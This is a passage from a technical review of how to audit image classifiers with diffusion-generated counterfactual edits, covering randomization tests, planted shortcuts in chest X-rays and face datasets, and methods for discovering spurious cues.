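With a two-class classifier, the flip rate could vary widely from one random network to another. If the edits are meant to make faces look old, a random network that labels almost every face "old" would get a flip rate near 100%, while one that labels almost every face "young" would get a rate near 0%. We couldn't tell from either figure whether the edits show anything about the network.

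Väth and colleagues propose rejecting every edit that the target classifier does not assign to the chosen class. This is a sensible precaution, and it would have discarded all the random network's edits in their experiment. DiME already counts edits that miss the chosen class as failures. But the check tests only whether an edit changed the decision, not what caused the visible features. It would accept 99% of AlexNet's edits, including anything the helper added to them. It would also accept edits toward "old" from a random two-class network that classifies every face as "old".

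### DiME without guidance

The simplest version of the test removes the classifier altogether. When Jeanneret and colleagues switched off DiME's guidance, 8.6% of the labels still flipped, against 97.9% for the full method. Guidance therefore caused the great majority of flips, but noising and denoising alone changed the labels of some faces. Most of these faces were probably near the boundary between the classes, since the classifier gave their new labels an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.92 for DiME's successful edits. For such faces, a flip doesn't show that guidance caused any particular change.

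The unguided edits also lay further from the originals, with an average L1 distance of 0.0492 against 0.0430 for the full method. Jeanneret and colleagues had switched off all of the guidance, including the perceptual and L1 terms that keep the face close to the original, so the larger distance doesn't show that the classifier makes edits smaller. They hadn't expected the full method's images to be slightly more realistic than the unguided ones, and they suggest that the perceptual term explains this too.

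The two distances also come from different faces, because Jeanneret and colleagues averaged only over successful edits. These were 8.6% of the faces without guidance and nearly all of them with it. The few faces that flipped without guidance may have changed more than usual, which could be why they flipped. So the figures don't establish that unguided edits are larger on average, but they do show that noising and denoising can change a face by about as much as a complete DiME edit. We can therefore learn very little about the classifier's part in an edit from its size.

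To isolate that part, one would set only the classifier's term to zero, keep the closeness terms, and average over all faces, whether or not their labels flipped. One would also have to measure changes in attributes, because the average pixel distance could be the same for an edit that added glasses as for one that slightly darkened the background.

### Criticisms of randomization tests

Researchers who work on saliency maps have criticised the tests on several grounds, and most of the criticisms apply to edits too.

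Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A heatmap for a random network may therefore highlight the digit, and a heatmap for a trained network should highlight it too. The two heatmaps then look alike, even if the method responds to the network.

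They designed tasks in which the right heatmap would be different. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In another, they put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now gave clearly different heatmaps for trained and random networks, and in the second task it highlighted the espresso.

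Something similar could happen with edits. In the two-attribute model, the unguided change makes a young person with grey hair noticeably older. An edit towards "old" would therefore age this person whether the classifier was trained or random, and the two results might be hard to tell apart. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the method ignores the classifier. The auditor can avoid this by including faces and target classes for which the unguided change moves away from the target, or by building a task where the correct explanation is known.

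Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test favors methods that produce noisy heatmaps. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between two heatmaps, depends on how the pixel values in matching patches vary together. The paper proves that heatmaps with no such relation score close to the minimum similarity, so a method that outputs pure random noise would appear extremely sensitive to the network. Consistent with this, in experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation did badly on the weight-randomization test but clearly beat plain gradients on a test that blurs the highlighted regions and checks how much the classifier's score falls.

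This objection applies especially to diffusion edits, because the process that generates them is random. A method that starts from more noise will produce more varied edits, and so will appear more sensitive to the classifier, unless the auditor reuses the same noise when replacing the classifier.

Their other objection is that a randomized network may still behave partly like the original. When they randomized only the upper layers of VGG-16, its heatmaps kept much of their structure. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a good explanation should leave the lake unmarked both before and after randomization. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals around each layer, randomizing one layer left the scores for the thousand classes strongly correlated with the original ones, so a similar explanation was correct.

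The same caution applies to edits guided by a classifier with a randomized last layer. Its lower layers may still detect glasses, and the random last layer may happen to give glasses a positive weight for "old". An edit that adds glasses would then correctly show what that network uses. Randomizing every layer mostly avoids this. However, Adebayo and colleagues note that even a fully random network has useful internal representations because of its architecture, and an explanation may reflect that architecture.

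Binder and colleagues also summarise an objection by Sundararajan and Taly that the original test discarded the signs of the heatmap values, and that integrated gradients passed once the signs were kept. For edits, this means counting attributes gained separately from attributes lost, because adding grey hair to as many faces as it is removed from is a different result from only ever adding it.

None of these critics rejects the basic idea of the test. Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing a network should affect an explanation of it, but they want the test used only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass. Yona and Greenfeld think that, even when done carefully, the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods. On their view, passing is weak evidence, and in the two-attribute model a pass was compatible with either source of the grey hair.

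*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two ways to repair the test. One averages over noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes after full randomization, which avoids comparing two heatmaps. The paper reports more reliable results with both. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents the same two changes.

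Averaging is easy to apply to edits, since we can make each edit with several sets of noise and average the attribute changes. The complexity measure is less promising. A random network's heatmap becomes more complex because its gradients are noisy. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomizing the weights makes the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Denoising removes much of that noise in a diffusion edit, so the result may look as simple as an unguided edit.

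### A fairer version of the test

A version that takes account of these problems would go roughly as follows.

1. Choose a varied set of photographs, and fix the settings and every random draw for each one.
2. Make the edits with the trained classifier. Then set only the classifier's term to zero and make them again, leaving closeness terms, masks, helper networks and prompts as they were.
3. Repeat with several fully randomized copies of the classifier, and with several copies trained on shuffled labels. Rescale their gradients to the length of the trained classifier's.
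4. Repeat all of this without the helper network or prompt, if the method has one.
5. Use oracle classifiers to count the attributes gained and lost in every edit, whether or not the label flipped.

Rescaling matters most for methods like DiME, which uses the raw class score. If a random network's gradient is tiny, its edits will be practically the same as unguided ones. They will differ from the trained classifier's edits, so the method will pass the test, but only because the random classifier had almost no effect.

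Copies of the classifier trained on shuffled labels should be less prone to this, and to the constant output of an untrained network. They have learned to tell their training images apart, so their scores should vary between faces and their gradients should be of ordinary size. Because what they have learned about age is arbitrary, their edits towards "old" may visibly change individual faces but shouldn't age people consistently.

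Several copies are necessary because a single random classifier is a poor baseline. Take the two-attribute model again, with a closeness weight of 1, a guidance strength of 4 and a correlation of 0.6. If a random classifier's weights on age cues and grey hair are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the guided change in hair also has mean 0, but its standard deviation is

$$4\sqrt{0.165^2+0.451^2}\approx 1.92$$

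The accompanying change the auditor wants to investigate was only 0.66. Averaging over about 90 random classifiers would reduce the uncertainty to 0.2. Fewer might be enough, because a real untrained network probably pushes much less along any named attribute. Setting the classifier's term to zero gives the same baseline without this scatter.

A random classifier pushes away from the age cues as often as towards them, so on average it leaves the hair as the unguided edit does, and neither baseline includes the 0.66. If grey hair appears with the trained classifier but not with the random ones, an auditor can rule out the unguided change, the helper and the prompt as its only source, but can't rule out the accompanying change.

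A brief search found no repetitions of the random-classifier test on diffusion methods from 2024 to 2026, although *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* cites both the original tests and the critique by Binder and colleagues. The method of Luu and colleagues is an obvious one to test. It drops the robust helper but gives the diffusion model a text description of the chosen class, which might still age the face when the classifier is random. It also uses a heatmap to choose the region that may change, so the auditor would have to run the test once with the original region and once with the region chosen for the random classifier.

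## Comparing classifiers trained with and without a known shortcut

Random classifiers can't rule out an accompanying change, so an auditor can instead compare two trained classifiers that differ in a single cue. The usual way to get such a pair is to plant a shortcut in one classifier's training data.

### The design

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a diffusion method would expose a classifier that judges age by glasses. She could proceed as follows.

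1. She selects training faces so that nearly all the old people wear glasses and nearly all the young people don't, and trains a classifier on them. Researchers call such data confounded.
2. She trains a sound classifier on balanced data, in which glasses are equally common among old and young.
3. She tests both on faces that break the pattern, such as young people with glasses. The shortcut classifier should get many of these wrong. If it doesn't, it never learned the shortcut and the test can't begin.
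4. She edits the same photographs towards "old" with each classifier, using the same diffusion model, settings and random noise.
5. She runs a separate glasses detector on every picture before and after the edit.

If glasses appear only in the edits for the classifier trained with the shortcut, the edits reflect what the classifier uses. If glasses appear in both sets of edits, the cause is something the two runs share, most likely the diffusion model. Both classifiers push the edits towards wrinkles, so anything the diffusion model tends to add to wrinkled faces should appear in both sets.

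### Smiling men and unsmiling women

The best-known version of the test links smiling to gender. Singla and others introduced it with progressive exaggeration, a method built on a conditional generator, and Jeanneret and colleagues describe it as the conventional check for later methods. Experimenters choose faces so that, for example, every man smiles and no woman does. They train a smile classifier on these faces and check whether edits that change the smile also change the apparent gender. This description doesn't specify which faces the generator is trained on.

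Jeanneret and colleagues object that the test is too extreme to show whether a method would reveal a spurious correlation in a real situation. In the test, only two attributes are linked, and the link is complete, whereas in CelebA many attributes correlate with smiling to different degrees.

The complete correlation also makes it unclear which attribute the classifier learned. If every man in the training set smiles and no woman does, a classifier can label all the faces correctly from the mouth alone, from gender alone or from any mixture of the two. An edit that leaves gender unchanged may then correctly explain a classifier that learned the mouth. Only testing the classifier on smiling women and unsmiling men can show which it learned. As with the circles and squares, a diffusion model trained on the same faces would probably change both attributes whatever the classifier used.

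Still, a method that misses a complete link seems unlikely to find a weak one, so the test may be worth keeping as a minimum requirement. Three later studies planted incomplete links, and their results help show whether the objection matters in practice.

### Dots and pacemakers on chest X-rays

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared edits for a classifier that relied on a shortcut with edits for one trained to avoid it. They drew a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels at the centre of most of the chest X-rays that showed pneumonia. They report adding the dot to 90% of these X-rays, but the counts in their table come to 78% of them and 10% of the healthy ones. In their other set of X-rays, which had a natural shortcut, a medical device such as a pacemaker was visible in 91% of the patients with pleural effusion,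 a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and in 9% of the healthy subjects.

Both classifiers were trained on the same confounded images. One used ordinary training, which minimises the average error. The other used Group-DRO, which treats the four combinations of disease and shortcut as separate groups and gives more weight to the groups on which the classifier does worse.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much each edit changed the shortcut by training a detector for it and taking the absolute difference between the detector's outputs before and after the edit. They call this the spurious correlation latching score. It is 0 if the edit leaves the shortcut alone, and close to 1 if a clearly visible dot disappears or a new one appears. With the dot, the score was 0.80 for the ordinary classifier and 0.12 for the Group-DRO classifier. With medical devices, it was 0.76 and 0.22, respectively.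 The usual measures differed little between the two classifiers. On the dot images, structural similarity to the original was 98.0 for the ordinary classifier and 98.4 for the Group-DRO classifier, and the edits changed their outputs by 0.91 and 0.96, respectively.

The edited images are consistent with the scores. Edits to images of sick patients changed the dot or removed the device for the ordinary classifier, but mostly changed the lungs for the Group-DRO classifier.

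The generator was a Cycle-GAN, not a diffusion model. One of its two networks turns sick X-rays into healthy ones, and the other does the reverse. Kumar and colleagues trained both under the supervision of the classifier being explained, so each classifier had its own generator. The difference in scores still comes from the classifiers, since nothing else differed by design, but a generator trained under a particular classifier's supervision differs from a diffusion model trained before anyone chose the classifier.

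The low scores are more impressive than they look. A Cycle-GAN contains discriminators, networks that compare its output with real images of the target class. If those real images came from the same confounded set, as the description suggests, about 90% of the healthy ones had no dot. The discriminator could then have learned to reject "healthy" edits with a dot, whichever classifier was in use. The edits for the Group-DRO classifier mostly kept the dot anyway, probably because other parts of the training objective reward staying close to the original.

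The remaining 0.12 could come from the generator or from the classifier, because Group-DRO reduces reliance on a shortcut without removing it. In a later dot experiment by the same research group, a Group-DRO classifier correctly classified 90% of sick patients with a dot and 62% of those without one.

### A diffusion model with a biased classifier

Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran that later experiment in *DeCoDEx*, replacing the Cycle-GAN with an unconditional diffusion model. Much as in DiME, a classifier term and a perceptual term guide each denoising step. They added the dot to 89% of the training X-rays with pleural effusion and 14% of the healthy ones. The resulting classifier relied almost entirely on the dot, recognising 97% of the sick patients with a dot in the test images and 2.2% of those without.

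When the shortcut was a dot, edits of healthy X-rays towards "sick" added dots, and the latching score was 0.74. When it was a medical device, the score was only 0.20. The device classifier also relied on its shortcut much less, recognising 93% of the sick patients with a device and 75% of those without. These two results fit the idea that edits track the classifier, since less reliance should then mean less change in the cue. But a pacemaker with its wires is harder to draw or erase than a dot, which could also explain the lower score.

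The score for devices is also far below the 0.76 that Kumar and colleagues got for their ordinary classifier, although both groups used pleural effusion images from the same public dataset, CheXpert, with similar proportions of devices. The two studies used different generators, and their classifiers differed in architecture and amount of training data, so there is no way to tell which of these differences lowered the score.

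Fathi and colleagues don't state which X-rays they trained the diffusion model on, and they show no edits for a disease classifier without the shortcut. The closest they come is a pair of edits made to explain the device detector itself, which removed the devices and left the signs of disease in place. The edits therefore changed with the classifier, but two images are weak evidence.

DeCoDEx mainly aims to stop edits from changing the shortcut. It adds the gradient of an artefact detector to the guidance, which counteracts the classifier whenever the classifier pushes towards adding or removing a dot. This cut the latching score from 0.74 to 0.06, and every label still flipped.

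That flip rate is strange, because the same classifier labelled only 8% of real healthy X-rays containing a dot as healthy. When DeCoDEx gave sick patients healthy-looking lungs and kept the dot, the classifier labelled every edited image healthy. Healthy-looking lungs alone can't explain this. The edits may exaggerate the signs of health, or they may contain faint changes that act like adversarial examples. Fathi and colleagues acknowledge minor changes throughout their edited images.

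Some evidence suggests that the visible changes were also genuine. When Fathi and colleagues added 200 of the edited images to the training data and retrained the classifier, its accuracy on healthy X-rays with a dot rose from 8% to 53%. An auditor still should not read these edits as a description of the original classifier, because it relied almost entirely on the dot, which DeCoDEx leaves unchanged.

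### A watermark on celebrity faces

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of repairing biased classifiers, one of which depends on counterfactual edits. One of the shortcuts they used was a watermark. They added it to the bottom right corner of 1,000 CelebA faces, half of them smiling, and made it bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. The accuracy of a classifier trained on these images averaged 51% across the four combinations of smile and watermark and was 7% in the worst one, so it had in effect learned to classify faces by the watermark.

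The diffusion model was also trained on the same confounded faces. The editing method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, first trains a copy of the classifier with smoother gradients, then follows those gradients instead of the classifier's own. It includes a step meant to restrict each edit to a single feature.

In one example, the edit made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unsmiling. A 98-to-2 split in both classes gives a correlation of 0.96. At that correlation, the two-attribute model with a closeness weight of 1 would change the smile by 0.89 for every unit of change in the watermark. The step that limits each edit to one feature may explain why the real diffusion model didn't change the smile. It may also matter that the mouth is far from the watermark and was still visible in the noisy picture, so the model didn't need to guess it. Some edits can therefore avoid accompanying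 changes even with a heavily confounded generator, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

Delzer and Bender also used an unbiased classifier, trained on balanced data, to judge the edits. If its predicted class did not change, the edit counted as false, a sign that the biased classifier had used the shortcut. This check misses edits that change both the mouth and the watermark, which would count as true whether the biased classifier or the generator caused the watermark to change.

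Their experiments also show that a dataset may contain shortcuts besides the planted one. In a set of blond and non-blond faces where gender was the intended shortcut, an analysis of the classifier's heatmaps grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender. In a set of tissue images, the same analysis picked out a black bar that appeared by chance in only one class. Such accidental correlations are likely with a few hundred training images, and a sound classifier trained on a different sample may differ from the shortcut classifier in its use of several unintended cues.

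### Does an incomplete link make the test more realistic?

These studies suggest that how extreme a test is depends only partly on the strength of the link. When about nine in ten sick patients had the dot, Fathi and colleagues' classifier failed on nearly all those without it. When almost the same proportion had devices, it still recognised three quarters of those without them. Delzer and Bender used the same 98-to-2 split for the watermark and for gender in the blond faces, but accuracy in the worst group was 7% with the watermark and 38% with gender. They attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on cues that are easy to learn. A network has to infer gender from several features, such as the beard, chin and make-up, while a watermark is always in the same corner.

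Jeanneret and colleagues are right that the smile-and-gender test is artificial, but making the link incomplete doesn't make it realistic. When a cue is easy to learn, the classifier relies almost entirely on it whether the cue matches the label in 90% or 100% of the training images. Classifiers that combine a shortcut with the real signs, as the device classifier did, are more realistic. To audit them, we need to know whether the edits change the cue in proportion to the classifier's reliance on it, which requires a series of classifiers trained on weaker and stronger links.

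### Four combinations of classifier and generator

The sound classifier protects against one kind of error only if the auditor also knows what the diffusion model has learned. Suppose she trains the diffusion model on faces in which nearly all the old people wear glasses. The model may then add glasses when it makes a face look older, even if the sound classifier guides the edit. Glasses would appear in the edits for both classifiers, and she might conclude that the sound classifier uses them or that the editing method is useless. The chest-drain edits made without any classifier suggest that this can happen.

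The remedy is to vary both networks, which gives four combinations.

| | Generator trained on balanced data | Generator trained on confounded data |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut classifier** | The cue should change. If it doesn't, the method misses a shortcut that the classifier uses. | The cue should change, but either network could be the reason. |
| **Sound classifier** | The cue should stay as it is. If it changes, the cause is the unguided change, an auxiliary model or a correlation nobody planted. | Any change beyond that in the balanced column comes from the generator's learned correlation. |

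In the two-attribute model, with the same settings as before, the guided change in the cue is 2.00 in the top left cell, 2.46 in the top right, 0 in the bottom left and 0.66 in the bottom right. Comparing rows within a column gives the effect of the classifier, and comparing columns within a row gives the effect of the generator. The bottom right cell matters most to an auditor because the generator has usually seen the same data as the classifier, and she wants to know how many false alarms that causes.

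The experiments above cover the table unevenly.

| Experiment | Generator | Generator's training images | Classifiers explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Cycle-GAN, trained separately for each classifier | Healthy and sick X-rays, apparently the confounded set | Shortcut and Group-DRO |
| Fathi and colleagues | Unconditional diffusion model | Not stated | Shortcut, and a device detector |
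| Delzer and Bender | Diffusion model | The same confounded faces as the classifier's | Shortcut |

Kumar and colleagues come closest to filling the right-hand column, but their generator changed along with the classifier. The watermark example belongs in the top right cell. No two of these experiments use the same classifier and differ only in the generator's training data, a comparison that would measure the generator's contribution directly.

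The missing runs would be fairly simple with an artificial cue. The experimenter would train one diffusion model on X-rays with the dot placed according to the disease and another on the same X-rays with the dot placed at random. The second, balanced set has to contain dots because a diffusion model that had never seen one might erase it from every picture, and the latching score would then be high even for a sound classifier.

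A good result with dots might not carry over to faces. A black dot is large and high-contrast, so it should still be visible in a partly noised picture. The diffusion model can then detect whether there is a dot without inferring it from the state of the lungs. Thin spectacle frames or a few grey hairs are more likely to vanish in the noise. To test the generator properly, a planted cue should be about as fragile as the cues the auditor worries about.

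Balancing a natural cue is harder. To make glasses equally common at every age, the auditor has to discard faces, and those she keeps may still differ in hair colour, make-up or the year of the photograph.

### Classifiers that differ only in their last layer

Gemou and colleagues retrained only a classifier's last layer, its head, and found that two classifiers can give different counterfactuals even without a planted shortcut.

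For one classifier of film posters and plot summaries, the share of examples whose label the counterfactual search could flip varied by up to 59 percentage points between heads, while accuracy varied by 2 points. For a classifier of film reviews, the share varied by 33 points with no change in accuracy at the precision reported. This pattern did not hold on chest X-rays, where the share varied by 6 points with one network. With another network it varied by 36 points, but accuracy also varied by 14, so those heads weren't equally good.

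Much of the variation comes from the distance to the decision boundary. Gemou and colleagues estimate this distance by dividing the gap between the two highest class scores by the length of that gap's gradient. When they strengthened the head's regularisation, the average distance changed but accuracy hardly did. Predictions from heads with a more distant boundary flipped less often within the fixed search radius.

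Their search used no image generator, but the result matters for diffusion edits because a classifier with a distant boundary needs stronger guidance before the label flips. DiME, for example, raises the classifier weight until the label flips. The accompanying change grows with the guidance. In the two-attribute model, a classifier that needs 1.5 times as much guidance would turn the hair 0.99 greyer instead of 0.66, even though neither classifier uses hair. An auditor comparing a shortcut classifier with a sound one could mistake this kind of difference for an effect of the shortcut.

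With several classifiers of each kind, she can check that the difference between the kinds is larger than the spread within each. Besides the usual edits that stop when the label flips, she should make edits at the same guidance strength for every classifier and compare the change in glasses with the change in wrinkles.

### Searching for images on which two classifiers disagree

A planted shortcut has to be known in advance. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use a diffusion model to look for differences between classifiers that nobody has named. Given two classifiers *f* and *g* and a class *y*, they search for an image *x* that solves

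$$\max_x\; p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$$

so that *f* is confident of the class and *g* is not. The generator is Stable Diffusion, which learned from a large collection of captioned images. The search starts from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. It then adjusts the starting noise and the numerical codes that stand for the prompt, with a separate code for every denoising step. The denoising adds no fresh randomness, so the program can trace the gradient of the objective back through the whole chain.

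They first checked the method on a known difference, that robust classifiers rely more on shape than ordinary ones do. When the search favoured a robust classifier over an ordinary one, the images kept the object's shape but became smooth and cartoon-like, with little texture.

The more useful comparison was between a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet and a CLIP model. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with the text of each class name. The search found several kinds of picture that CLIP got wrong and ConvNeXt didn't, and in each case the picture matched part of the class name. CLIP classified plain waffles as "waffle iron", stone arch bridges as "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the search produced the words "space bar" in front of a picture of outer space.

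Stable Diffusion reads its prompts through a CLIP text encoder, so it may share some associations with the classifier being tested. Augustin and colleagues therefore looked for the same errors in real photographs. They searched LAION-5B, a large web collection of captioned images, with descriptions such as "an image of waffle" and "an image of a spoon on a wooden table", and CLIP made the same mistakes on the pictures they retrieved. In the ImageNet validation set, CLIP labelled 7 of the 50 viaducts (14%) "steel arch bridge". The sample is small, but none of the photographs had been generated or edited by a model.

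Confirming the errors on real photographs gives stronger evidence than an edited picture, because the diffusion model only suggested where to look. The search can still miss errors on images the diffusion model can't draw. Real photographs also show that an error happens, but not which feature causes it. To find the cause, the paper edits the misclassified viaducts towards "viaduct" and concludes that CLIP seems to tell viaducts from steel bridges by the shape of the arch. This conclusion depends on the diffusion model again, because Stable Diffusion may have learned that viaducts and steel bridges have different arches. Testing it would take photographs of bridges that differ in the arch and in little else.

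## Checking a suspected cue by changing it alone

An auditor can test a cue in faces the same way, by changing it and little else. If glasses keep appearing in her edits towards "old", she adds glasses to the original photographs with a tool that has no connection to the classifier, and compares the classifier's scores before and after. In the two-attribute model, this test recovered the weight on hair, which could not be determined from the edited image.

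*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a software agent that automates the procedure. The agent changes one aspect of a picture with a text-guided editor and records the classifier's scores on the edited picture and on real images.

### Painting glasses onto a face

Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, ran this test by hand on a regressor, a network that outputs a number instead of a class. Theirs predicted a person's age and was trained on more than 500,000 photographs labelled with ages. They then edited photographs of people marked "young", aiming for a predicted age of 80, and photographs of people marked "old", aiming for 10.

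They made edits for the same regressor in two ways. An adaptation of ACE mostly changed skin texture, adding wrinkles or smoothing them away. The other method used a diffusion autoencoder, a diffusion model that draws a face from a short code describing its main features, and changed that code along the regressor's gradient. It often added glasses or earrings. An auditor who used only the first method would probably never have suspected glasses.

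Ha and Bender then took a subset of the CelebA-HQ validation photographs and masked the area around the eyes in a commercial image editor. The editor filled in the masked area from the prompt "a person wearing glasses". The predicted age rose by about five years or more, averaging seven and reaching eleven in one case. The effect seemed larger for men.

This is good evidence that the regressor responds to glasses, but the experiment is small and informal. Ha and Bender don't give the number of photographs, and they report no control edit, such as repainting the same area without glasses. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) illustrates how much a control can matter. It edits the part of a picture that an image-and-text model refers to in its stated reasons, then counts how often the model's prediction moves in the expected direction. The prediction moved that way after 66.7%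 of the targeted edits, but also after 46.1% of random edits and 49.1% of irrelevant ones, which is roughly what one would expect if unrelated edits moved the output up or down by chance.

All the shifts in Ha and Bender's experiment were upward, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a systematic side effect is harder to exclude. Along with the glasses, the editor redrew the skin around the eyes, where wrinkles show most. In *F?D*, adding glasses to generated faces made the skin more wrinkled. Some of the seven years could come from added wrinkles.

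Glasses account for about seven of the 60 years needed to move a face from a predicted age of 20 to 80. So glasses are a real cue for this regressor, but most of the change in predicted age must come from something else. Ha and Bender also describe the earrings as a likely spurious feature, but they report no separate test of them.

The test doesn't show why the glasses appeared in the original counterfactual. The autoencoder may well have added them because glasses are more common on older people in its training photographs. This hardly matters for an audit of the regressor once the separate test has shown that the regressor responds to glasses.

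### Why a label that doesn't flip proves little

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) got an apparently opposite result in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. They tested a classifier that labels CelebA faces young or old, and changed attributes with StarGAN, a generative adversarial network that redraws a photograph to match a list of yes/no attributes. In their main example, the classifier labelled a man and a woman young. Adding glasses changed neither label, but grey hair changed the man's to old.

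They then computed, over the test photographs, the probability that adding one attribute to people who don't already have it is enough to change the classifier's label from "young" to "old".

| Change | Probability that the label flips to "old" |
|---|---|
| Grey hair added | 0.318 |
| Glasses added | 0.002 |
| Make-up removed | 0.000 |
| "Young" set to false | 0.972 |

The second row leaves open whether this classifier uses glasses, because a label flips only if the edit changes the score by more than the face's distance from the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier with weights (0.90, 0.33) in the two-attribute model changes its label at a score of 0. The dark-haired woman at (−1, −1) scores −1.23. One unit of grey hair raises this to −0.90, so she is still labelled "young" even though the classifier uses hair. In the same way, seven extra years wouldn't make a 20-year-old "old" for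 Ha and Bender's regressor. The two studies tested different networks, which may really differ in how they use glasses, but an auditor should compare the scores and not only the labels.

The last row of the table reports a different effect, one that includes the changes an attribute causes in other attributes. Bjøru and colleagues connect the attributes in a causal model, which they built partly from the data and partly by asking a language model which way each influence runs. In their model, age influences both grey hair and glasses, so setting "Young" to false raises the probability of both. The calculation then averages the classifier's output over versions of the face with and without each of them.

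The result, 0.972, shows that the classifier would usually call these people old if they were old, but not which signs of age the classifier uses. When the calculation left hair and glasses as they were, the probability was still 0.966. Across the whole group, then, nearly all of the effect comes from other things StarGAN changes when it makes a face "not young", presumably features such as wrinkles.

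### Moving one component at a time

An auditor can add a cue to an image only if she has already thought of it. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, try to use the same method both to find candidate cues and to test them.

Bender and colleagues start with a CelebA classifier for blond hair, a label that correlates with being female, wearing heavy make-up and looking attractive. Several fast methods make one kind of edit per classifier, moving the face straight across the decision boundary. If the classifier relies on gender as well as hair, that direction mixes the two, and a single edit changes hair colour, gender and make-up together. Bender and colleagues attribute the mixture to the classifier's direction, not to the image generator. They may be right in this case, but a generator with the same correlations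 would produce a similar picture.

Their method, DiDAE, avoids the mixed direction. It starts from the list of numbers, *z*, that a pretrained image network such as CLIP computes for a photograph. A "dictionary" splits this list into components, each with its own direction *v*ₖ and an amount *c*ₖ. An edit changes one amount:

$$z'=z+(c'_k-c_k)\,v_k$$

The new amount *c*′ₖ is the component's highest or lowest value in a set of validation photographs. A diffusion model trained to generate images from lists of component amounts then generates the new image. It reuses the original photograph's noise, as in Rasal and colleagues' method, so the pose and layout mostly stay the same. This step does not use the target classifier's gradient.

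For the blond-hair experiments, the dictionary has two directions, fitted to CelebA's labels for blond hair and "Male". For ImageNet, Bender and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions that another research group had found in CLIP without labels. They rank these directions for a given classifier as follows.

1. They fit a simple linear copy of the classifier that uses as few components as possible. The components it uses are the candidates.
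2. For each photograph and each candidate, they move that component to the end of its range. If the linear copy predicts no change of label, they skip the edit.
3. They draw the edited picture and give it to the real classifier.
4. If the label flips, they run the picture through CLIP again to check that the component really moved in the requested direction. Only then does the flip count.

The last two steps change the ranking a lot. In one experiment, Bender and colleagues planted a shortcut by training a classifier only on fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The linear copy predicted 444 flips for the water-jet component. The real classifier flipped on 109 of those pictures, and 92 of these also passed the check on the component. The water jet ranked first, as it should. A component that an automatic naming tool had called "hertfordshire" had the second most predicted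 flips, 309, but only 4 remained after both steps.

They also ranked components for a classifier of freight and passenger railway cars, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs with no planted cue. The top component changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate cue. Railway tracks came next, with 40 confirmed flips, and then graffiti. To repair the classifier, they edited pictures along the tracks component, added them to the training data with their original labels, and trained it further. The average accuracy over the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

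That improvement is too small to be strong evidence. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting the one freight car would raise the four-group average by about 0.9 points, more than the reported gain. The fireboat result is more convincing because accuracy on pictures without a water jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, while accuracy on pictures with one hardly changed.

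The tracks component also shows that changing one component can change several visible things at once. Bender and colleagues report that these edits often rearrange the whole scene instead of adding rails, and that many end up as a view down an empty track, which the classifier calls a freight car. These edits reveal a fault in the classifier, but they don't test the effect of rails alone. The check in step 4 confirms that the intended component moved, but it doesn't require the others to stay the same.

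Their warning about scores applies to many of the earlier tests too. Most measures of an edit's quality rely on other classifiers, such as a separately trained copy of the target or an oracle. A pattern that is meaningless to people can fool all of them if it transfers between networks. On the blond-hair task, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, the method in the watermark experiment, flipped the predictions of both the target classifier and a separately trained copy for 96.5% of photographs, against 58.9% for DiDAE. But Bender and colleagues found that it often did so by painting masks and textures that don't belong on a face. They therefore give most weight to whether training on the edits as extra data makes the classifier more accurate on real photographs, because meaningless patterns wouldn't improve its accuracy.

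### Photographs with the cue but without the object

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) had already found the graffiti cue for freight cars, along with the water jet for fireboats. It tested both without editing any images, by looking for real photographs that show the suspected cue but not the object. DiG-IN follows the same idea when it searches a web collection for CLIP's errors.

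They found suspected cues without counterfactuals, by splitting the internal features of a robust classifier into components for each ImageNet class. They then generated a picture for each component by starting from a plain grey image and changing it to maximise that component. One component for "hummingbird" produced a bird feeder with no bird. A person went through the ten most promising components of every class, at about 45 seconds per class, and a second person checked the ones marked as spurious. This left 322 spurious features in 233 of the thousand classes.

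Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the nine million photographs in the public OpenImages collection by how strongly each one activated the component, then kept those that showed the cue but not the object. Four classifiers, three of them ordinary ones not used in the search, labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They labelled bird feeders "hummingbird" even when a bee was on the feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

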